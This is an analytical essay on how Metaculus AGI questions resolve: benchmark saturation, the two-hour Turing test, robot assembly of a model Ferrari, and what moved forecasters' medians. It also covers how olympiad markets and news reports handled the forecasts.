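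The best current models very likely have the ability. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, a model has to rebuild a piece of software without seeing its source code. According to Clark, in *Import AI 466*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours on one program that Epoch and METR think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, far longer than an interview problem would take.

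Being able to solve the problems doesn't guarantee a score of 90%, because some test cases reject correct programs. For instance, a problem may allow any valid answer when the test passes only one. Other test cases are too weak, which inflates scores. When DeepMind's AlphaCode team hand-checked programs that had passed all the APPS tests for 50 problems, 60% of the programs were wrong.

Even a few test cases that wrongly reject correct output can put 90% out of reach. Suppose a problem has 20 test cases, and one test case in 200 has this fault. If the faults are spread at random, a perfect programmer passes all 20 with probability 0.995^20, or about 0.90. Faults probably cluster in certain problems, which would make the highest achievable score higher. That ceiling depends on how many interview-level problems have such a fault, and a judge would learn more from reading a strong model's failed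 programs than from its score.

What happened to both benchmarks is common. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast host says that most benchmarks now "saturate" within months, and that really good ones last a year or two. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Developers then have little reason to run it on their next model, so they move to harder tests.

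This is a problem because the question requires every result to come from the same system. A new model with the other required abilities may have no published score, and an old model that has the score may lack those abilities. Even MMLU alone has caused delay. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) was still open in July 2025. But both benchmarks are public, and anyone with access to a model could run them. If these were the only unresolved requirements, Barnett's committee could reasonably treat them as met in substance.

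### Two hours with a hostile judge

There is much less evidence on the Turing test. The 2025 study in which GPT-4.5 passed as human gave judges only five minutes, while Barnett requires two hours. Models have improved a lot since then, so one could plausibly pass a two-hour test, but a short chat is weak evidence of whether a model could fool someone determined to expose it.

Barnett left the pass mark to the judgement of Metaculus administrators. He was stricter in 2022, when he wrote the Metaculus question on a "long, informed, adversarial" test and recommended it as a clearer definition of AGI. In that test, the judges and the human participants must all be experts on how AI systems fail. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants. If there are five, at least half the judges need to rate it as more human than only one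 of them.

A judge can also try to expose any commercial model simply by asking for help making a chemical weapon. The model will probably give the polite stock refusal that its developer trained into it, and few people talk like that. For a model to pass, someone would have to build a version that impersonates a person convincingly, which developers have little reason to do.

### Building the Ferrari

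The robot task is likely to be the last obstacle. To build a detailed model car, a robot has to read a step in the instructions, find the right part, turn it the right way round, hold it against another part, and fasten it with a tiny screw without breaking anything. It must repeat this many times, and an early mistake may only show when the bodywork doesn't fit.

In February 2026 this looked a long way off. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control. The closest task it covered was assembling IKEA furniture, which it put in its lowest category, "early research stage". In the best demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks while a person did all the screwing. Robots could plug in rigid connectors such as HDMI with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each one. The main bottleneck was transfer to new objects; for example,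 a robot that could open one lock with a key had not been shown to open others.

Their IKEA task is stricter than Barnett's because it bars training on the particular piece of furniture and allows only four times as long as an average person would need. Barnett set no time limit and did not forbid practice on the kit, so a company could collect recordings of people building this one car, train a robot on them, and film its best attempt.

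Something similar happened after the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots in September 2025, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his tests within months. Rivière and Denain note, however, that the company Physical Intelligence collected new training data for its attempts, under nine hours for most tasks, and that its robots succeeded only about 52% of the time. A judge could cite Barnett's phrase "general robotic capabilities" to reject a robot that can build only one kit, but the phrase doesn't specify how to identify such a robot.

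The more surprising progress has come from language models not built for robotics. In August 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could operate a four-legged robot, and it couldn't do the tasks. People with Claude's help needed 181 minutes. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports that in May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes. Opus 4.7 failed to return a ball to its starting point, which the people had also struggled to do. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics and attributed the improvement to general scaling.

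Steering a robot dog is very different from handling small screws, and performance depends heavily on how the model connects to the robot. In other experiments, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. That setup might not meet the "unified" requirement, because the controller is a separate, specialised program.

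Those experiments predate GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked for a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth version was remarkably good.

A demonstration by the developer's own staff is weak evidence, but more systematic tests followed. The robotics company XDOF runs a benchmark of 16 tasks, each attempted 30 times, on real two-armed robots. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The new model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which earlier systems had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

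Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of whether models can learn such tasks with little practice. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This design addresses the transfer problem that Rivière and Denain stressed, although a simulated object is easier to handle than a real screw.

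Precision matters most for the Ferrari test, and robots have only just started to improve at it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into an index that rates systems by their odds of beating an older system. On precision tasks, the index shows no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading system's odds in three months. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed for robots, so it is easier to imagine a single system passing all of Barnett's tests. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system can do at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But robots remain slow, and most of the tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

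Google DeepMind has taken the more traditional route of training a model specifically for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the company's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success at closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, at taking a mug off a hook from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

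In the headline result, a humanoid robot handled car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) explains that the robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order. It didn't assemble anything, so the task was not close to building a car. Google did not disclose the number of attempts. One model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands.

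A success rate of 96% would also be poor for a long assembly job. If a kit had 100 steps and the robot got each one right 96% of the time, it would finish without an error in only 1.7% of attempts. If it noticed every failure and could retry once with the same chance of success, each step would work 99.84% of the time and the robot would finish 85% of its kits. Whether robots can build the Ferrari soon depends heavily on whether they can spot and undo their own mistakes, and a snapped part is harder to undo than a cross-threaded screw.

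Playground projects that, if progress continues at its pace since September, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months of data is a very short basis for a twelve-month projection. Even so, the February assessment of furniture assembly is already a poor guide to how far robots are from assembling the model Ferrari that the question requires.

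### Does general intelligence need hands?

People disagree about whether the robot task belongs in the question. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks whether humanoid robots aren't useful yet because they have bad bodies or bad brains, and she leans towards brains. If she is right, a system that can't build a model car is missing something that most people would count as intelligence, such as judging how a part will move when pushed. The results of 2026 support her, since a newer language model was enough to double the score on XDOF's tasks in two months, and robot hardware improves much more slowly.

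The opposing view is that a system able to do all desk work would matter just as much even if it couldn't do physical work. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano grants that human-level AI would need cheap human-like bodies to do physical labour. But he considers the automation of research and development far more important for forecasting, because it would radically shorten the time to everything else, presumably including better robots. On this view, the requirement to assemble a model Ferrari makes the general question resolve too late, because the AI that forecasters care about could arrive before a machine can build the car.

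Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that used a similar list but replaced the robot task with Montezuma's Revenge. The median forecast was 2060 among the tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 2046 among its experts. Both were later than the 2040 that Metaculus showed for the general question at the time, so the choice of forecasters seems to have affected the dates more than the robot task did.

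Others worry that the question is too easy even with the car task. A developer could train one network on all four tasks without making it good at much else, and none of the tests involves managing a project for weeks. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had a 76% probability that the system that resolved the question would not meet the market creator's own standard for AGI, though only seven people had traded.

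For most decisions that a forecast could inform, Christiano's view seems stronger, because automated research would change the world well before robots were common. The car is also a poor sign of automated physical labour. Cotra's debating partner in Asterisk expects 10 to 20 years between the first humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots that would transform physical work. The Ferrari could therefore be finished too late to serve as a warning of automated research, and many years before robots replaced most manual workers.

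## Whether forecasters predict the capability or the resolution

The general question will stay open if no robot can build the Ferrari, or if one can but nobody asks it to. The Metaculus medians are forecasts of when the questions resolve, so they reflect opinions about both AI and the people who test and judge it.

### Three parts of a resolution date

First, a system with the required abilities has to exist. Then someone has to run the required test on it and publish the result, which might take a week or never happen. Finally, a judge has to accept the result.

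Aguirre's rules for the weak question backdate the resolution to the day someone first described the system in public, so a delay in judging doesn't change the date. But a strict judge who rejects the system can move the date by years, because resolution then depends on another system or another test.

An invented example shows how much the last two parts can matter. Suppose everyone knows that a capable system will exist on 1 January 2027. Its developer may enter it in a suitable contest in June 2027. If the developer doesn't enter, or the judge rejects the result, the question will certainly resolve at the next contest, in June 2030. Forecasters give a 60% chance that the developer enters in 2027 and a 90% chance that the judge would then accept the result. The chance of a resolution in June 2027 is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is over half, so the median resolution date is June 2027.

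Then the developer's chief executive calls such contests a waste of time, and forecasters lower the chance of entry to 50%. The chance of a resolution in 2027 drops to 0.45, and the median moves three years later, to June 2030, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Doubts about the judge would have the same effect. If the chance of entry stayed at 60% but the chance of acceptance fell to 80%, the chance of a resolution in 2027 would be 0.48, and the median would again be June 2030.

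Real forecasts move more smoothly, because people spread their probability over many dates. But a reader who saw only the two medians would probably conclude that AI progress had slowed.

### How the medians moved

In 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave three medians for the weak question: 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 about a year before the article, and January 2026 when it appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported a median of 2036 in February 2021, so the median must have risen again before it fell to January 2026.

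The readings from 2025 onwards come from copies of the Metaculus pages. The third column is the time from the reading to the median date.

| Date of reading | Weak question | Wait | General question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | 15 years | – |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | under 3 years | October 2031 |
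| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | 11 April 2028 | about 2 years | August 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| After June 2026 | 3 September 2027 | under 15 months | 8 November 2030 |

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the weak question's median moved more than a year further into the future, even though AI was improving quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored various groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had expected too little. Superforecasters were furthest off, and company leaders were the main group to expect too much.

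A change in forecasters' views about AI could explain why the weak question's median moved later in 2025, but it fits early 2026 poorly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks the published views of well-known forecasters. During 2025, only Todd moved his date for AGI earlier, while several others and the Metaculus community moved theirs later. But everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier, while the weak question's median kept getting later.

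New forecasters could also have changed the median without anyone changing their mind. This may well have mattered at the start, when a few arrivals could easily shift a median of about 20 people. The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747. New arrivals are a poor explanation for the later period, because 1,663 people had forecast on Anthony Aguirre's question by July 2025 and Metaculus still showed 1.7 thousand the following June, so newcomers made up at most about 5% of the total. Returning forecasters may have mattered more, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts extra weight, but the published totals don't show who updated.

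The passage of time explains the shift much better. In July 2025, forecasters put 25% of their probability on dates up to 28 December 2025, 50% on dates up to 2 May 2027, and 75% on dates up to 9 May 2030. The year ended without a resolution, which ruled out the first 25%. If a forecaster changed nothing else, their new median would be the midpoint of the remaining 75%, which is the old 62.5% mark, between May 2027 and May 2030. If forecasters had spread their probability evenly over those three years, the new median would be November 2028. They probably put more of it on the earlier part, which would make the new median roughly mid-2028.

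The actual median in spring 2026 was April 2028. The passing of time was therefore enough to cause the whole shift, and forecasters may even have become slightly more optimistic about the remaining dates. The calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because past dates keep some of their probability under the backdating rule. For example, a judge could decide in 2027 that a system from 2025 had qualified.

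The general question provides a check on this. In October 2025, forecasters put only 25% of their probability on dates before October 2028, so a few uneventful months removed almost none of it. If they had become more pessimistic about AI, or about whether anyone would run a long Turing test, the general question's median should also have moved later. In a spring 2026 copy of Anthony Aguirre's question, which also shows the general one, the general median had moved ten months earlier, while the weak question's median had moved six months later. The passing of early dates would produce this difference, which the other explanations don't easily account for.

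Testing delay is therefore not needed to explain the later dates forecast in early 2026, but it may help explain why the weak question's median was so distant to begin with. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks for a system that can learn the game in under 30 minutes, whereas the weak question allows 100 hours. Yet the game question's median was 28 February 2026, more than a year before the weak question's median as of August 2025. Perhaps the 61 people who forecast the game were unusually optimistic. Otherwise, forecasters must have expected something else to delay the weak question's resolution, and the obvious candidate is that nobody would organise the Turing test.

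In the latest reading, from Metaculus some time after June 2026, both medians had moved earlier, by almost ten months on the weak question and more than two years on the general one. A change of view about AI is the natural explanation, since time passing alone can only push a median later. We don't know the exact date of the reading, so forecasters may or may not have already heard about GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge that September.

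### The argument over what forecasters are answering

All of this assumes that forecasters read the resolution criteria. When the medians were around 2027 for the weak question and 2032 for the general one, David Mathers and a critic of Metaculus argued online about whether they do.

The critic thought both dates were far too early given the criteria, which limit the SAT exams allowed in the training data. Turing test judges could also expose a model by asking about chemical weapons and waiting for it to refuse. According to the critic, anyone who expected a resolution within three years had to believe that someone would solve both problems by then. The critic suspected that forecasters were reporting how close AGI felt rather than when the question would resolve, and called this a sign of "epistemic rot" in a site that is supposed to be good at forecasting.

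Mathers agreed it was unclear whether people were forecasting the criteria or their own idea of AGI, but he blamed the questions. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do most office jobs, which involve work that lasts for weeks. Someone who thinks full automation is decades away could therefore reasonably forecast an early resolution.

Mathers also brought up the refusals but drew a different lesson. Refusals could make a model fail the Turing test however intelligent it became, so the question might resolve well after the arrival of AI that many people would call AGI.

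The critic has a point about the far end of the forecast. In July 2025, forecasters gave dates after 2200 a 1.5% chance, and on Anthony Aguirre's question at the end of August they gave 2.3%. That's very little for a question that depends on a discontinued contest and a training rule that almost no language model meets. If forecasters were taking those conditions literally, more of them should have considered that the question might never resolve.

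But an early median doesn't show that forecasters ignored the criteria, because someone who read them carefully could also have given an early date. Aguirre's voting committee might well overlook a technical breach of the SAT rule. A developer could switch off the refusals for a single test. And if Metaculus annuls the question, nobody gets a score, so forecasters have no reason to set aside probability for that outcome.

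Manifold's market on whether the general question is too weak addresses Mathers' worry that a system could pass the tests without being very general. Its price of 76% is an estimate of P(not C|Q), in the notation of the first section, but a very rough one because the market has so few traders. The market's creator will judge whether any basic limitation stops the system from doing things like running a company or developing new medicines, and may poll a few AI safety researchers if the answer is unclear.

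### Inconsistent medians

Some people treat contradictions between Metaculus forecasts as evidence that forecasters aren't reading the questions. A commenter defending Metaculus in an online argument admitted that the site was full of contradictions. A question with stricter conditions could have an earlier median than one with looser conditions, and the median on one AGI question implied a 4% chance that AGI already existed.

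The commenter attributed this to a lack of time. Metaculus has thousands of questions, each with a long text, and nearly all the forecasters are unpaid volunteers. Only 601 of them had earned more than 1,000 points, which a person could do in under an hour. In 2022 the general question's median moved seven years in about two months, from June 2036 in July to July 2043 in September. It's hard to believe that either the prospects for AI or the chance of someone running the test changed that much in that time.

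This suggests that many forecasts come from people who looked at the question only once. They may have read the criteria in full, but their forecast is weak evidence of what they would think today.

Some forecasts only appear to contradict each other. The median waits for two successive events can't simply be added, because if both waits have a long tail of late dates, the median of the total would be later than the sum of the medians. In its latest reading, Metaculus gave a median of 28 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. Adding that to September 2027, its median date for weak AGI, gives the absurd result that superintelligence arrives in January 2030, ten months before the first system that can pass Barnett's tests. Manifold's mirror of the general question shows 2036, years later than Metaculus, but that number is an average, and a small chance of a very late date pulls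 it up.

### Traders who bet on the judge

Traders often explain their bets in the comments, and some were clearly predicting the resolution rather than the capability. The creator of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* planned to resolve it using his own judgement and that of a majority of industry experts. One trader asked what would happen if the experts believed a system could pass the Turing test but nobody had run the test. The creator replied that he was betting No, even though he more or less expected weak AGI to exist by then, because he doubted the experts would recognise it.

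A much larger market concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Paul Christiano had given an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025, and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had given at least 16%. A reader of Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set up a play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had done it.

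Yudkowsky and Christiano weren't predicting quite the same thing. They started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition whose rules required developers to release the AI publicly before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano forecast whether an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal. Forecasters rarely put a number on the effect of the rules alone, but Christiano later wrote that he would have said 10% instead of 8% if the rules had allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of that year.

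Traders worried about who would grade the answers. When one asked, Yudkowsky replied on Manifold that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled and write it up. Another trader repeatedly considered betting but decided against it because solutions appear online the day after the contest. Any model released later in the year could have seen them, and a company might then claim to have filtered them out. The result would depend on whether "two random people" found the test fair, and this trader didn't think anyone could be more than 80% sure of that.

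Someone replying on Manifold objected that the two weren't random people, and gave different reasons for staying out: the organisers might choose problems that are hard for AI, and the leading companies might not put much effort into this contest. Others thought DeepMind might not want to pay for the attempt. One Manifold trader suggested that a company might even keep a gold-medal system secret if it looked like a step towards powerful AGI.

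Christiano eventually posted detailed rules. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but would give no partial credit. The system had to finish each day's problems within the 4.5 hours that students get. If a company with a very expensive system didn't reveal how long the system had taken, he would assume it had exceeded the limit. A company also couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. These rules made his judgment much more predictable, but didn't ensure that any company would enter.

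The price had reached 85% but was down to 45% on 12 July 2025, just before the students sat the exam. Someone who followed it put it at about 26% a week later and attributed the fall to the lack of news that anyone was trying. The fall may also have reflected independent tests in which public models did badly on that year's problems. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind then announced unofficial gold medals. The price had been falling while both companies already had the capability but hadn't announced it.

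The programmer Simon Willison quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the olympiad's own coordinators graded and certified Google's result, and that DeepMind delayed its announcement at the organisers' request.

Other markets on the same olympiad resolved differently because their rules differed. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No because outsiders couldn't use either winning system. One trader objected that researchers were still finding better ways to prompt the older models. The market's creator refused to count a paper that did this, because its researchers had given the model hints and because anyone who has seen the solutions can unintentionally steer a model towards them.

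A similar question on the real-money site Polymarket used the IMO Grand Challenge and another organised prize as its sources. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* shows Yes shares selling for a tenth of a cent after the deadline, so traders were almost certain that the medals wouldn't count. Before the contest, a commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another trader guessed that the real-money markets required an open-source AI. If that was the reason, the traders as a group had read the rules and taken them into account in their prices.

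Some copies of the main Manifold market have the heading "Resolved N/A" and the date 9 December, even though they include comments about events from the following spring. The heading almost certainly belongs to a second version of the market. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* explains that selected markets had a second version that paid prizes people could exchange for dollars. This version shared a page and comments with the play-money market, but Manifold's staff resolved it separately. A trader who asked on Manifold why the prize version had closed was told that the company had set it up in haste and the criteria weren't good enough. The play-money version continued with the same criteria.

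### Questions that settle on a company's claim

Some questions avoid the problem of testing by asking only what a company says. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI laboratory would claim to have developed AGI that year, according to the related forecasts shown on a copy of Anthony Aguirre's question. Another question asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI. Metaculus resolved it No.

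A judge can settle such a question in minutes, but the forecast then depends heavily on what the company has to gain from the claim. A company might announce AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the word for years to keep regulators calm. Deciding what counts as a claim can also be difficult. When OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived, a judge could reasonably have ruled either way on whether OpenAI had claimed it, because he was a senior executive but was giving his own opinion.

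Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* has a resolution rule that contradicts its title. The market relies on credible announcements from major laboratories or on peer-reviewed publications, and it resolves No if no such announcement comes by the end of 2027. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and reads only the title would buy Yes and lose under that rule.

### Telling the two kinds of forecaster apart

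The most direct check would be to ask each forecaster when a capable system will exist, when someone will publish the required test, and when a judge will accept it. Forecasters who are predicting the resolution should be able to explain the gaps between the three dates, while those who are predicting AGI would probably give one date and struggle with the others.

An experiment would be better still, because people may invent a testing delay when asked about it. Researchers could show two random groups the same criteria, one under Aguirre's original title about "Artificial General Intelligence" and the other under the current "weakly general" title. If the medians differed, some people must be responding to the title as well as the criteria. Two more groups could see the same title with and without the limit on SAT exams in the training data. Careful readers should give earlier dates without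 the limit, unless they expect the judge to ignore it.

Metaculus has already changed the weak question's title and the general question's MMLU requirement, so its records might contain a rough version of this experiment. Someone would need to compare the same people's forecasts just before and just after each change, and check that no major AI news came out in the same weeks. Forecasters' reactions to news that affects only the testing would also be useful evidence. The end of the Loebner contest, for example, gave forecasters a reason to move their dates later only if they were predicting the resolution rather than AGI.

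No study seems to have done any of this for the Metaculus questions. The olympiad markets come closest, since people priced one event under several sets of rules, but the traders and the stakes differed between markets. The teams in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament wrote down the reasons for their AGI dates, and a researcher could count how many of those reasons mention the test or the judge.

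## How journalists and researchers reported the Metaculus dates

Most people who come across a Metaculus date get it from an article or report and never see the question behind it. Some writers leave out the question's resolution criteria, and some describe a more powerful AI than the criteria require. Others put the date next to forecasts of quite different things and treat them all as one body of evidence.

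### Claiming more than the tests show

In 2022 John Halstead published a book-length report on climate change that argued other global risks, including AI, were more pressing. As part of his evidence, he wrote that Metaculus forecasters expected AI systems "better than humans at all relevant tasks" in 2042.

The reported date could have come from either of the two main Metaculus questions, since both had medians in the early 2040s at some point that year. Neither question covers the outcome reported with the date. A system could pass every test in both and still be worse than people at running a school or discovering a drug.

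A reader asked Halstead how he had got his description from the criteria. Halstead replied that he thought this was what AGI meant and that the criteria implied it, though he agreed they didn't state it. He offered to change the report. The reader answered that it depended on whether forecasters were predicting the criteria or the question's "vibe", and expected the criteria to matter quite a bit. The forum post introducing the report seems to have kept the original sentence. The claim that passing the tests amounts to AGI in the everyday sense needs an argument separate from the forecast.

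The mistake probably did little to weaken Halstead's conclusion, which also relied on the dangers of engineered pandemics and nuclear war, but it made his evidence on AI look stronger than it was. His next sentence cited a model by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that put transformative AI at about 2040. If Metaculus forecasters expected a system to pass four tests in 2042, they presumably expected AI to transform the world some time after that. The two sources therefore disagreed, although their similar dates made them seem to support each other.

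In a 2021 online question session with Cotra, one participant had already made a similar mistake, treating the weak question as a forecast of "fully general AI". Another pasted in the criteria and pointed out that they were considerably weaker than what Open Philanthropy meant by transformative AI. The first admitted to not having read the criteria carefully enough. The second was forgiving, because other people had misread the same question, and thought that forecasters and Metaculus should do more to make titles match criteria. The current title includes the word "weakly", which helps only if writers repeat it.

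Some people defend the stronger reading when challenged. After GPT-5's release, a post warning that AGI could be catastrophic cited both Metaculus questions. A critic objected that passing the tests would not imply any danger, since a developer could train GPT-5 to pass most of them without making it better at anything else. The post's writer replied that a system able to pass such different tests would be general enough to do AI research too, and could then improve itself. They conceded that training for the tests might work, but said nobody seemed to be doing it.

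The author amended the post to explain that AGI could automate AI development. That made the argument easier to follow, but the post still didn't explain why a system that passes the tests should be able to do AI research. That step most needed evidence, which the Metaculus dates can't provide.

The critic suggested forecasting automated AI research directly, but admitted that this was hard to do well. In one Metaculus question, forecasters predict when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write speech-transcription software "from scratch". Some commenters argued that this had already happened, since a coding model can download public data and write a standard training script of under a hundred lines. The question's background text is about AI that designs better versions of itself, which is much harder.

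### What a headline leaves out

The Decoder headlined its 2023 article "Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026". The date came from the weak question. The article described some of the criteria for both questions further down, so anyone who read that far could have worked out that "human-like" was an exaggeration.

The article also misstated the criteria. Anthony Aguirre wrote that a typical graduate could easily do each of his four tests, but the article described a system able to do "all the tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform". The four tests cover only some of those tasks. The article also said that the stricter question required a robot that could assemble "a car", but the criteria specify a 1:8 scale model.

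An older copy of The Decoder's article had a summary box that omitted the word "weak". The box also said that the date had moved about 25 years earlier within a year, but the article's own dates, October 2042 and January 2026, are less than 17 years apart. A later copy has no box, which could reflect either a correction or a site redesign.

At least one reader took the headline as a date for AGI. In July 2023, someone reposted The Decoder's article on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog and commented that they were "still in the 2029 camp" and expected superintelligence five years after AGI.

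Keeping the word "weak" doesn't solve the problem if the surrounding text is about something else. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI*, a page by a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, covers how long people expect "AGI or superintelligent AI" to take. The first answer it gives is the median of 2027 from Metaculus's weak AGI question. Metaculus forecasters don't treat weak AGI and superintelligence as the same. On a separate question about how long superintelligence will take to follow weak AGI, the middle half of their answers runs from about eight months to almost ten years.

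### Combining unlike forecasts

Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, handled the general question more carefully. The World Economic Forum reprinted its article as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023). Roser gave the median as 2040 and referred readers to the Metaculus page for the definition. He also warned that definitions varied widely between forecasts, and that Cotra's transformative AI would change the world far more than the system described in the Metaculus question.

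Roser still combined all the forecasts in his main chart, which covered 812 AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra, 1,128 people in total. From this he concluded that most people who study the question see a 50% chance of transformative AI within 50 years. But the experts in the latest survey had forecast machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the Metaculus forecasters had forecast AI that passes four tests, and only Cotra had forecast transformative AI. The Forum's headline attributed all the forecasts to "experts", although Roser's text says the Metaculus forecasters aren't experts in AI.

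Roser warns readers about definitions but doesn't show how much they matter. The surveyed experts had a median of 2061, about 20 years later than Metaculus. The chart can't show whether this gap comes from the experts' harder milestone or from the choice of forecasters. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave a date about 20 years later than Metaculus, for nearly the same list of tests, so the choice of forecasters could account for the whole gap.

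*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises Metaculus's general question as too strict on robotics and too loose on long projects and original science. Its summary table still lists five groups' dates for a 25% chance of AGI in one column, from 2026 to 2047. The definitions underneath wrongly give the tournament the same definition as Metaculus, though the tournament had no robot task. The table also gives an old Metaculus date of 2027, while the text gives a newer one of 2029.

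An online scorecard from mid-2026 shows how combining forecasts from different sources can create an apparent trend. Its table of AGI dates includes Elon Musk's prediction of 2026, the Metaculus median of 2033, and a median of 2040 from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, though that survey's actual median was 2047. The author acknowledged that the definitions varied, then concluded that "expert medians" had fallen from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. Because the 2033 figure comes from Metaculus rather than the researcher survey, much of the supposed fall comes from switching to different people answering a different question.

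A dashboard that averaged the dates would hide the problem. At the latest reading, the two main Metaculus questions had medians of September 2027 and November 2030, which average to April 2029, a date that neither question's forecast gives as its median. If the weak question, which has the earlier median, then resolved and dropped out of the average, the dashboard's date would slip by 19 months to November 2030 just as AI reached a milestone.

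A table can avoid this by giving the definitions as much space as the dates. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three forecasts this way for Korean readers. One is the prediction "AGI 2027" from investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, and Lee lists its definition as "none". Another, from the expert panel LEAP, has a median of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The third is about AI that can take over coding at AI laboratories. Readers of the table are unlikely to average 2027 and 2050, and can see that Benaich will struggle to grade his prediction next year.

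### When the direction can be trusted

The usual reply to these complaints is that the trend matters more than the date. 80,000 Hours concedes that the Metaculus definition has problems but argues that its graph reflects a broader pattern of falling estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, similarly calls the direction robust but warns that precise dates depend heavily on definitions. It names Metaculus' "weak" and "strong" thresholds but gives one figure for both, a fall from 50 years to five, counted from 2025. That figure roughly fits the general question in early 2025, but the weak question's median was then only about two years away.

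It is reasonable to treat a shift in a Metaculus date as a sign that the AI readers care about will arrive sooner or later than previously forecast, provided the gap between that AI's arrival and the question's resolution stays the same. The gap can change if Metaculus edits the criteria, if different people start forecasting, or if developers find a way to pass the tests without building the wider ability.

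The large fall before the 2023 article passes this check. The general question's median moved about 26 years earlier in roughly a year, which is hard to attribute to any of those causes. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that definition doesn't depend on an SAT exam or a model car. The two shifts aren't fully independent, since both groups had just seen ChatGPT. Still, it's fair to conclude that informed people had come to expect advanced AI sooner. How much sooner is less clear, because the same researchers' date for the automation of all jobs moved by 48 years.

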